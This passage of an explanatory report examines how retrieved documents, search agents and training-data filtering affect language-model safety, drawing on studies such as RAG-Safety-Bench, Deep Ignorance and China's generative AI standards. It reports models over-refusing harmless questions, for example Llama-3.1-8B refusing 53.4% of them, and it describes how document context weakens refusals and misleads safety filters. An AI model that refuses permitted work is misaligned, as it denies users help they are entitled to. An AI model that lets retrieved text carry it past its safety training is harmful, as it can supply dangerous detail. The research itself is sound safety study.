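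Even authoritative documents can disagree. Ren traced 16 apparent errors by the models to contradictions within the collection. Editors of a single reference work such as UpToDate can settle such conflicts before a doctor sees them, but a developer who combines guidelines from many organisations has to find them first.

### Who can inspect the tools

Anyone can examine MAM-AI, but OpenEvidence offers its free service to American clinicians and checks their credentials before giving them full access. Nadler argues that doctors' training lets them judge how far to trust an answer. American regulators also rely on doctors' judgment. According to Lazarus, the Food and Drug Administration gave AI decision-support tools more freedom in January 2026, as long as doctors can independently check the reasoning.

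The restriction is reasonable because a summary written for a cardiologist could mislead a patient. But it also keeps out people who could find faults. A patient cannot look up what the doctor's tool recommended or left out. Medical librarians often help hospitals choose reference works, but many have no clinical licence, so they may be unable to inspect a tool that their readers use every day. A company could give librarians accounts without opening the service to the public.

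Clinical tools are harder for researchers to test because the companies that make them usually don't sell automated access, which lets a researcher run hundreds of questions at once. Makers of general models do. Oermann's team had to type every question into the clinical tools by hand. The NOHARM researchers also started by hand, and got automated access for the published results only after they had released sample cases and their grading method. Nadler now promises access case by case, if OpenEvidence can tell researchers how to do the tests properly. Wolters Kluwer says it evaluates each request carefully. The companies therefore still have a lot of control over who tests their products and on what terms.

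Automated access may also give different results from the product doctors use. In NOHARM, answers that researchers collected by hand scored lower than answers from automated access for every tool they tested both ways. The hand tests were mostly earlier, so the tools may have improved in the meantime. A hospital that wants to rely on such scores should still try some of its own questions in the version its doctors will use.

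## Experiments on whether safe documents make answers safe

The harmful answers from the Zanzibar prototype were mistakes in reply to reasonable questions. A curator also has to consider people who ask for something dangerous, such as help with a crime or a weapon. Experiments by several research groups since 2025 only partly support the assumption that a collection without dangerous information cannot supply it.

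### Eleven models with Wikipedia

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven language models 5,592 harmful questions. The questions came from nine existing test sets and covered 16 categories, from malware and physical harm to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. Each model answered every question once without documents and once with the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia, which the researchers had split into about 20.5 million passages. When they supplied passages, they told the model to use only those. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

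The researchers also checked the passages. They counted a passage as unsafe if two models agreed that it contained a harmful answer to the question, and a set of five passages as unsafe if any of them was. By this standard, 94.7% of the sets were safe. The table shows how often seven of the eleven models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
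| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to almost none of the questions on its own, but to 7.9% of them when given safe documents. The rate rose in nine of the eleven models, though it hardly changed in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One exception was Zephyr, whose makers had removed its safety training, so it had little safety to lose. The other was Gemma-7B, which An and colleagues think only looks safe because it is bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions even though the passages contained the answers.

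Unsafe documents had a much bigger effect, but the search seldom found any. If a curator had removed them all, and the affected questions had then had the same rate of unsafe answers as the rest, Llama-3-8B's overall rate of unsafe answers would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

The study probably overstates the problem somewhat. Its definition of unsafe includes legal and financial advice that many people would welcome from a library service. That does not explain the whole rise, because Llama-3-8B became less safe in all 16 categories. The document check was also biased towards labelling passages safe, because two models had to agree before a passage counted as unsafe, so some of the "safe" sets may have contained details useful for unsafe answers.

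### Where the harmful content came from

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models had written from safe documents. In some, the model had put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, one passage explained why people deny climate change and how to answer them, and the model turned it into a speech promoting denial. In others, the model had added information it had learned in training, although the instructions forbade this.

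A single passage was enough to change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to make it worse. The researchers suspect that safety training does not carry over well to work with documents, because developers mostly train models to refuse harmful questions asked on their own, and a request to summarise sources looks like a different task. This is plausible, but they did not examine the inside of a model to test it.

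Better vetting would not have prevented either kind of answer, because the passage on climate change denial belongs in a good collection and a curator cannot remove what the model already knows.

### The same questions with four kinds of document

The safe passages in that study were whatever the search returned, so some were much closer to the question than others. Indira Saravanan and Fraser built their benchmark, RAG-Safety-Bench, to separate these cases. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer, in 20 categories such as fraud, cyberattacks, chemical weapons and self-harm. Five open models then answered 346 of the questions under four conditions:

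- **No documents:** the model answered from its own knowledge.
- **Answer present:** it received an article that contained at least part of the answer.
- **On topic:** it received articles, usually three, on the same subject but without the answer.
- **Random:** it received articles on unrelated, harmless subjects, again usually three.

The researchers supplied the articles directly, because a poor search engine might miss the dangerous one and make the model look safe. The table gives the share of accurate answers, meaning those that contained the specific harmful information requested, so higher figures are worse.

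| Model | No documents | Answer present | On topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model gave the harmful information far more often when an article contained it. Gemma's rate nearly tripled, and Llama's rose more than sixfold. All five models answered 82 to 92% of harmless questions correctly when they had the right document, so none was safe merely because it couldn't understand the documents. The researchers had expected the models that read best to give the most harmful answers, but the correlation was negative (−0.70). With only five models, that could easily be chance.

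On-topic articles that didn't contain the answer lowered the rate in three models and raised it slightly in Phi and Qwen. The increases were about eight extra questions for Phi and five for Qwen in a single run, so they are close to no change.

Random articles gave the lowest rates, which suggests that a large amount of text is not enough by itself to weaken a model's safety training. The rates were low partly because the models abstained, which protects people only as long as the answer is missing from the articles. Phi gave accurate harmful answers to 3.2% of the questions with random articles and to 41.0% when an article contained the answer.

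### Accurate answers and harmful answers

Three AI safety judges also rated every answer, because an accurate answer may be harmless, for instance when it describes a historical event, and an inaccurate one may still be dangerous. An answer counted as harmful if at least two judges flagged it. The share of harmful answers was lower than the share of accurate ones, but it was also highest when the answer was in the documents and lowest with random articles.

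With on-topic articles, judged harm for Gemma, Llama and Ministral was about the same as without documents, or lower. It was slightly higher for Phi. On-topic articles made Qwen's answers harmful noticeably more often, even though its accuracy barely changed. In one case, Qwen refused to answer a question about chemical weapons when it had no documents. Given on-topic articles, it said they lacked the information but offered general advice anyway. The accuracy test checks only for the expected answer, so it can miss this kind of advice.

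Web pages also affected some models more than others in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), which rated the answers of eight open models for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.25 with a page that warned against the harmful activity. Unrelated pages caused no such rise. Qwen2.5-7B was among the most affected, rising from 1.97 to 2.90. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose only a little, and Gemma-3-12B's did not rise at all. RAG-Safety-Bench also tested these three models, and on-topic articles made only Qwen's answers more harmful. The harmful details in the answers were often missing from the web pages, which suggests that they came from the models' own knowledge.

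The 2025 finding therefore holds, but less generally than An and colleagues suggested. Safe documents on a dangerous subject can lead some models to reveal harmful knowledge, while other models abstain. The kind of request probably matters too. The 2025 questions included requests to write guides and speeches, and a related passage is useful for writing those. Most RAG-Safety-Bench questions are requests for particular facts, and an article that lacks the requested fact is little help.

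### Search agents and refusals

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used four small open models and GPT-4o-mini to build search agents that choose their own searches. They compared each model on its own with three agents built from it, one that could search Wikipedia and two that could search the open web. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused, averaged over the five models.

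| | No search | Wikipedia | Open web (two agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 97% | 80% | 78% and 83% |
| Harmful tasks on websites | 84% | 63% | 61% and 60% |

Nearly all of the drop came with access to Wikipedia, and opening the rest of the web added little to it. This suggests that a more respectable source may not solve the problem, although nobody has vetted Wikipedia for safety.

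Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean more harm. On the harmful questions, the average safety score with Wikipedia fell only from 4.91 to 4.53 out of 5. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also saw many harmless answers that were not refusals, in which the model pointed out the danger and explained how to guard against it. The drop on the website tasks, from 4.54 to 3.96, is more worrying.

Yu and colleagues then varied the amount and quality of the retrieved text, using a small Llama model. One document caused most of the change, and using ten documents or a much more accurate search made little further difference. They concluded that retrieved text weakens safety more or less regardless of its content. The results with random articles show that this conclusion is too broad. The agents always searched for text related to the request, so the experiment never tested unrelated text.

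Yu and colleagues also suggest that the agents' instructions partly caused the drop. An agent told to search, fetch and summarise may treat a harmful request as one more task to finish. If so, no choice of documents would reverse that part of the drop.

The effect also depended on model size. Access to Wikipedia lowered refusals of harmful questions by 31 percentage points in the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters) and by 6 in the largest (27 billion). For the website tasks, the drop shrank from 58 points to 21. The drop narrowed quickly as models grew, although, as Yu and colleagues emphasise, some of it remained at every size.

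### What a curator gains by removing documents

RAG-Safety-Bench gives the best evidence for removing dangerous documents. When models received related articles instead of the one containing the answer, their rate of accurate harmful answers fell by more than two thirds in every case. For Gemma, it fell from 74.9% to 8.7%.

However, the researchers wrote their questions to fit the articles, so the articles always contained a harmful answer to remove. An and colleagues used questions that other people had written without Wikipedia in mind, and the search found a harmful answer for only about one question in 20. The benefit to a real service will depend on what its users ask and how much dangerous detail its documents contain.

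A collection's subject may matter more than the vetting of individual documents. If someone asks about explosives on a service that holds only tax guidance, the search will return irrelevant passages, and the model will probably abstain. A medical library cannot exclude articles on poisons and overdoses, because its readers need them, so it should choose a model that handles them well.

Removing documents can also remove useful information. The harmful answers in RAG-Safety-Bench came from ordinary encyclopaedia articles, including articles on military equipment. If a school removed these articles, its chatbot could no longer use them to help history students, though anyone could still read them on Wikipedia. The benchmark counts each such answer as a failure, but it doesn't test whether withholding public information from a chatbot prevents harm. None of these experiments tracked what people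 did with the answers.

Harmful text in a collection can also stop a model from answering harmless questions. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave models harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, some of which were harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of them and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew, and it refused chemistry questions most often.

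This is a good reason to clean a collection even if nobody ever asks a harmful question. But the 53.4% figure may include some justified abstentions. In some of the sets, every passage was harmful and the model was told to use only those passages, so it may have had nothing suitable to answer from.

### How far to trust the judges

People rated only small samples of the answers in these studies, and AI judges rated the rest. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three AI judges using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and each of the other two.

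| Share of answers flagged as unsafe | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

The overall rates are similar, but the rates for individual categories differ widely. Some of these differences come from how harm is defined. ShieldGemma applied four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and fraud does not fit neatly into any of them. A majority vote cannot fully correct for this, because if ShieldGemma does not flag a fraudulent answer, the answer counts as harmful only if both other judges flag it.

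Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage, since all the judges showed broadly the same pattern across the four kinds of document. Comparisons can still mislead, because a judge will rarely flag a plain refusal by mistake but might flag a harmless summary of passages about malware. Models refuse more often without documents, so false alarms could make the effect of documents look larger than it is. For their main results, An and colleagues relied on one judge, which agreed with another 85% of the time.

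Refusals are also hard to judge. The model that sorted refusals by reason in RAG-Safety-Bench agreed with human reviewers about 85% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the model had labelled a reply as a refusal and the reviewers had not. In one such reply, the answering model claimed to lack the documents but answered the question anyway. The benchmark therefore probably overcounts abstentions.

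### Larger models and added safeguards

Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, and their largest model had 14 billion parameters. An and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but newer models have since replaced both. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, pages that warned against a harm raised the ratings of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, compared with an average of 0.45 for the open models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rating rose by 0.61, so not all commercial models are resistant. All the tests were in English, and most used Wikipedia.

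The main comparisons also left out the safeguards that a public service would normally add. The simplest is an instruction to consider safety before searching and to check the answer afterwards. When Yu and colleagues gave their Wikipedia agents such an instruction, the average refusal rate rose from 80% to 85% for the harmful questions and from 63% to 72% for the website tasks. These gains reversed less than half of the earlier drop in refusals.

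Filtering the finished answers can do more. After Nawal and colleagues applied such a filter, 5.1% of the answers with web pages were still harmful, compared with 3.6% of those without. But the filter also had a false-alarm rate of 21 to 25%, which is far too high for a library or a medical service.

Retrieved documents can also cause the filter to make mistakes. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five AI filters on the same harmful questions with and without harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed the verdict on about 11% of the questions, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the filters checked answers, about 8% of the verdicts changed. The passages tended to make harmful questions look safe, though they also reduced false alarms on innocent ones. An operator can avoid this problem by showing the filter only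 the question and the answer.

Developers can also train the model to answer safely. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that search agents gave harmful output up to twice as often as the models they were built on, and up to three times as often after training that rewarded only correct answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on both ordinary and harmful questions. The training rewarded correct answers and safe, helpful replies, and penalized unsafe search queries. The model's harmful output fell by more than 90%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same. Curators who rent a model and can't train it can still test several with their own documents before choosing one.

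## Removing dangerous material from training data

A curator who rents a model cannot remove what it learned in training, but its developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out. A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns from a vast amount of text, largely from the web. If the developers delete dangerous documents before this stage, the model should have little dangerous knowledge to reveal.

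### Filtering out knowledge related to biological weapons

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology closely related to weapons work. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using unfiltered text for one model and filtered versions for the others.

The full filter worked in three steps:

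1. The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The resulting blocklist had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account from the research group that trained the models.
2. Software searched more than 400 million documents for these terms and approved any document that contained fewer than two of them.
3. A classifier, a small model trained on examples that experts and another language model had labelled, scored the remaining documents. The filter removed those that scored above a threshold.

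The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as the training. For the main training text, the researchers skipped the third step and removed every document with two blocked terms, or 8.4% of the total. They compared the blocklist alone with the blocklist and classifier together on the text for the last stage of training, which had more specialist material. The blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the two together removed 5.0%.

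To measure the effect, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also added a harder version in which the model did not see the options side by side. On the harder version, models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering hardly changed their scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge.

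These results are encouraging, but the models were weak by commercial standards, and the test covers facts rather than the practical skills someone would need to make a weapon. Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and sometimes got models that were easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost any part of its training data.

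The researchers also tried adding false information to the training text, using biology documents that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten with errors. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject.

### Why the document collection matters more

The researchers then gave the models an open-book test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract at hand. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, even though they had not learned the subject in training.

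The same would happen in a retrieval system, so filtering the training data does not make the choice of documents less important. If a curator removes a dangerous document, an ordinary model may still have learned the same material in training. With a filtered model, the collection may be the only source of the dangerous detail, so removing the document achieves much more and adding one does more damage. Some models in the retrieval experiments gave harmful answers even from safe documents. A filtered model might do this less often because it would have less to add from memory. The open-book test cannot confirm this because it always supplied the answer.

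O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that runs its own model could connect it to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only. A vaccine laboratory and a school could then use the same model with different collections. Deciding whom to trust would be difficult because some people with legitimate needs, such as medical librarians, may not have a clinical licence. The arrangement also fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and connect to any documents.

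The researchers point out that someone who can search for a dangerous paper can read it without a model's help. This is less reassuring when the reader is a beginner, who may need the paper explained. The researchers' test doesn't settle whether beginners need that help, since a non-expert could have answered the questions using the abstract.

Circuit breaking, a further kind of training that disrupts a model's processing of text on the dangerous subject, did stop models from using the abstracts. It would presumably also hinder the vaccine laboratory. Filtering resisted later retraining on dangerous text for more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards, but no combination of defences withstood retraining followed by an open-book test.

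### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several classifiers by F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of dangerous documents that a classifier catches with the share of documents it flags that are dangerous.

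Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, had the highest F1 score in the classifier test, at 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so Chen and colleagues used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. They also tried combining the two, but that filter slightly raised the trained model's score on dangerous questions. They think the F1 scores may have been misleading, because language models wrote the test documents and real web pages are different.

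With the small classifier alone, the trained model's accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or about three fewer correct answers per 100 questions. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because guessing would give 25% and the model's margin over guessing shrank by a third. The unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing, so the experiment shows only that a filter can slightly reduce an already small amount of knowledge.

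The filter did not significantly reduce the model's other abilities at the setting the researchers chose. Stricter settings mainly reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

### When dangerous documents are rare

A classifier with a high F1 score can still remove far more harmless documents than dangerous ones. Suppose a developer has 400 million documents and one in 10,000 is dangerous, which makes 40,000. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The classifier catches 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are correct, called its precision, is

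precision = (c × d) / (c × d + w × (1 − d))

where d is the share of documents that are dangerous, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and w the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. If half the documents in a test are dangerous, precision is 99% and the F1 score is 0.97, slightly better than the best in Anthropic's test. In the real collection, where d is 0.0001, precision is about 0.9%.

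The table shows this classifier and two ways to reduce its mistakes. One is to raise the threshold, so that it catches only 60% of the dangerous documents but wrongly flags just 0.01% of the harmless ones. The other is to first run a blocklist that flags 98% of the dangerous documents and 8% of the harmless ones.

| Filter | Dangerous documents removed | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Harmless removed per dangerous one |
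|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 38,000 | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 105 |
| Classifier, higher threshold | 24,000 | 16,000 | 40,000 | about 2 |
| Blocklist, then classifier | 37,240 | 2,760 | 320,000 | about 9 |

The last row is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the classifier is as accurate on documents with blocked terms as on others. Those documents, such as virology lectures and public health guidance, are the hardest to classify. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier rejected about half of the documents that the blocklist sent to it in the last stage.

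A developer who wrongly removes four million documents out of 400 million can replace them with others, and both research teams kept the amount of training text the same in this way. But the mistakes won't be spread evenly across subjects. If three million of them fell among ten million documents on biology, the model would lose 30% of its documents in that field, and a test of general knowledge might not reveal the loss.

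The classifier acts as a curator, but an odd one by a librarian's standards, because it is used only to find reasons to reject a text. It does take more of the text into account than a blocklist, which checks for isolated words, like Asheim's censor. In *Deep Ignorance*, people chose the subject and labelled some of the examples, a language model wrote the list of suspicious terms, and software decided whether to keep each document. Authors would have no way of knowing that the filter had removed their articles.

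### What biologists may lose

Filters can spare harmless text by removing only part of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, dropping only the medical tokens did less damage to biology knowledge than dropping whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on biology questions.

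Both filters had a greater effect on larger models. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

Filtering out medical content also removed useful knowledge. On health questions that people commonly search for, the models with token filtering were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model. However, they learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Rathi and Radford had worried that filtering would make refusal harder to learn, since a model may need to know a subject to recognise a question about it.

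A study of protein models shows the cost to biologists more directly. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, and researchers use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Some developers already leave viral proteins out of the training data. To test the effect, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of five sizes with and without these proteins.

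Predictions for non-viral proteins stayed about the same, so most biologists would lose little. Predictions for viral proteins got worse, especially in the larger models. In the largest model, about 78% of the measured loss in predicting viral sequences came from one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. The filter made the model worse for HIV researchers but barely changed its predictions about mutations in the influenza family, a more obvious pandemic threat.

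Part of the explanation is that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance could fall the most there. Maiwald and colleagues also found that removing only some viral families mostly left predictions for the others intact. A narrower filter could therefore spare HIV research if the developer is willing to name the families that matter.

The protection was also cheap to undo. Retraining on the missing viral proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 in computing time, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if someone already had suitable text. Collecting suitable text about weapons could cost far more, but most protein sequences are public.

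### Hacking skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to a large commercial model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data because it planned to let anyone download the model.

Moonshot compared versions of the model on its own test of exploiting real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose.

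| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (rival open model) | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the released model is still very good at hacking.

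Moonshot removed security material from the later stages of training and kept general coding tasks, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), and both details help explain why the effect was so small. The new model was made by training Kimi K3 further, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it started with whatever knowledge Kimi K3 already had. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained from scratch. Hacking also depends heavily on understanding how programs work, so a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs will probably be good at exploiting them. A developer cannot remove the ability to find and fix bugs without ruining the product.

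For the same reason, the cuts may hurt people who protect computer systems. Defenders sometimes attack their own systems to find weaknesses, so *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends estimating how much a request would help defenders before a model refuses it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that avoiding research on attacks may leave defenders unprepared for opponents who do that research. It recommends keeping such work in secure, well-governed settings, but a downloadable model is not such a setting.

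Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Its test counts only successful attacks, so it does not show how much the cuts hinder these teams. A useful follow-up would give both versions old programs with known flaws and compare how many flaws each version finds and repairs.

### Could model builders imitate a library?

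All these filters remove material from a huge body of text. In *Fragile Foundations*, a report for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Washington (2025) proposes that developers instead build the collection deliberately. They would "imitate a library" by gathering documented material that represents different ideas, populations and regions, to serve the public. The closest model is a national library, which preserves a large body of knowledge over time.

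Washington's best example is BLOOM, a language model from an open research project whose main paper has more than 300 co-authors. The project's researchers trained it on ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection covering 59 human and programming languages, and documented where the text came from. People who knew the languages helped choose the sources.

To imitate a library properly, a developer would need a written selection policy, a catalogue of the training data and a way for people to object to what the data includes or omits. Washington also wants outside experts to be able to evaluate the model, and supports the principle that creators should give consent and receive credit and payment.

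The obvious objection to having librarians review training data is its scale. If they spent one minute on each of the 400 million documents in *Deep Ignorance*, and each worked 1,800 hours a year, reviewing them all would take about 3,700 years of work. People could instead choose publishers, archives and websites, and leave individual documents to software. Libraries already do something similar when they subscribe to databases of whole magazines, which is how sex advice got into school research tools. Software filtering also has problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality among the difficulties of filtering large training sets.

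Paying for material would also be expensive. One expert told Washington about an offer of only a few thousand dollars to include a recent book in a training collection. At $3,000 each, a million books would cost $3 billion. The largest AI companies could afford that, but a project like BLOOM could not. Washington concedes that asking for consent and paying for material puts companies at a disadvantage against competitors that do neither, and that reaching agreement on a collection would take time.

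A harder problem is that a model learns more from whatever appears more often in its training text, whereas a library reader can find a book even if there is only one copy. Washington gives the example of a new law that a model overlooks because its training text contains many more references to the old one. A developer would therefore have to decide how much weight to give each view, as well as whether to include it.

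Washington also wants training data to give "balanced and positive representations of everyone". Few good libraries would meet that standard, because a serious collection on lynching or genocide contains much hateful material. A model trained only on positive portrayals would explain history poorly.

O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers had said they filtered their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. They published their own code and models but withheld the documents they had filtered out. This was a reasonable precaution, since a public catalogue of removed weapons research would help people who would misuse it find it. A developer could still publish its criteria and the number of documents removed from each field, and let independent biologists inspect a sample.

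Even a successful objection would take a long time to have any effect, because a document wrongly removed from pretraining data stays out of the model until the developer trains another one. A library can reshelve a book the same day, and the operator of a retrieval system can restore a document almost as quickly. Developers therefore have good reason to filter training data only for the clearest dangers and handle disputed material in the document collection, where people can correct mistakes sooner.

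## China's rules on sources and refusals for AI services

The Chinese government sets the criteria for what AI developers must remove from training data. It also sets numerical limits on how much objectionable material a source may contain and how many ordinary questions a chatbot may refuse. American developers largely decide for themselves what to remove, and they seldom publish their criteria.

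### The rules in force

China's basic rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that companies or universities use only for research. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and use training data from lawful sources. If they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can suspend a service for serious violations.

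The Interim Measures give no thresholds. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set them in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document also known as TC260-003. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that kept the main thresholds and took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies now work from this standard and the Interim Measures. Newer rules supplement them, such as those on AI companions from July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

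The standard is officially a recommendation, but its stated purposes include supporting the registration and testing of services, so a company that wants to operate has good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated both texts, doubts that the government can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

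The 2024 document also barred companies from training on information that China blocks online. Read literally, the ban excluded the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked since 2015. The 2025 standard's section on training data does not repeat the ban.

### How a company tests its sources

A source can be a website, a data supplier or a published dataset. The procedure has four steps:

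1. Before collecting anything, the company checks a random sample from the source. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source.
2. After collecting, it samples the material again and applies the same limit.
3. It filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers, spot checks by people or other methods.
4. People check at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and there the figure is 98%.

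The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it every week.

The standard sets no sample size for the first two steps, although the size makes a large difference. If a company checks 100 pages from each website, a site where 4% of pages are objectionable should pass but would fail about 21% of the time, and a site with 6% would wrongly pass about 44% of the time. With 4,000 pages per site, both mistakes would be rare.

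The 5% limit also removes far more than the articles that break the rules. If 6% of a newspaper's articles break them, the company loses the other 94% too, including sport and science coverage. The filter in the third step could have removed only the 6%, though it would also make mistakes, as the weapons filters do.

These tests apply only to training data, not to documents that a chatbot looks up while answering. Its answers still have to pass the output tests.

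### Questions to refuse and questions to answer

A company also has to test what its model writes. It builds three banks of questions and should update them every month.

| Test | Size of bank | Questions sampled | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky questions of all kinds | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
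| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The sizes are minimums. With a sample of 300, the last row allows 15 wrongful refusals.

The questions that a model must not refuse have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A company therefore cannot pass by blocking every question that mentions Chinese politics.

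A specialised service has more freedom over which questions it must answer. A medical chatbot, for example, can leave Chinese history out of its bank of questions to answer, but the company must then add history to its bank of questions to refuse. Most curated services would abstain from history questions simply because the subject is outside their collection, whereas this chatbot is required to refuse them.

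The 2024 document included the two refusal rates among its main requirements. The 2025 standard gives them in an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text has only a general rule to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal and unhealthy content, and to answer all others.

### Common harms and political subjects

Both texts define unacceptable content by the same list of 31 risks. In its introduction to the 2024 text, CSET notes that some, such as copyright infringement and the disclosure of personal information, are widely recognised abroad, while others are specific to China's tightly censored internet. The table divides the list similarly.

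| Group | Harms most countries would recognise | Political or open-ended items |
|---|---|---|
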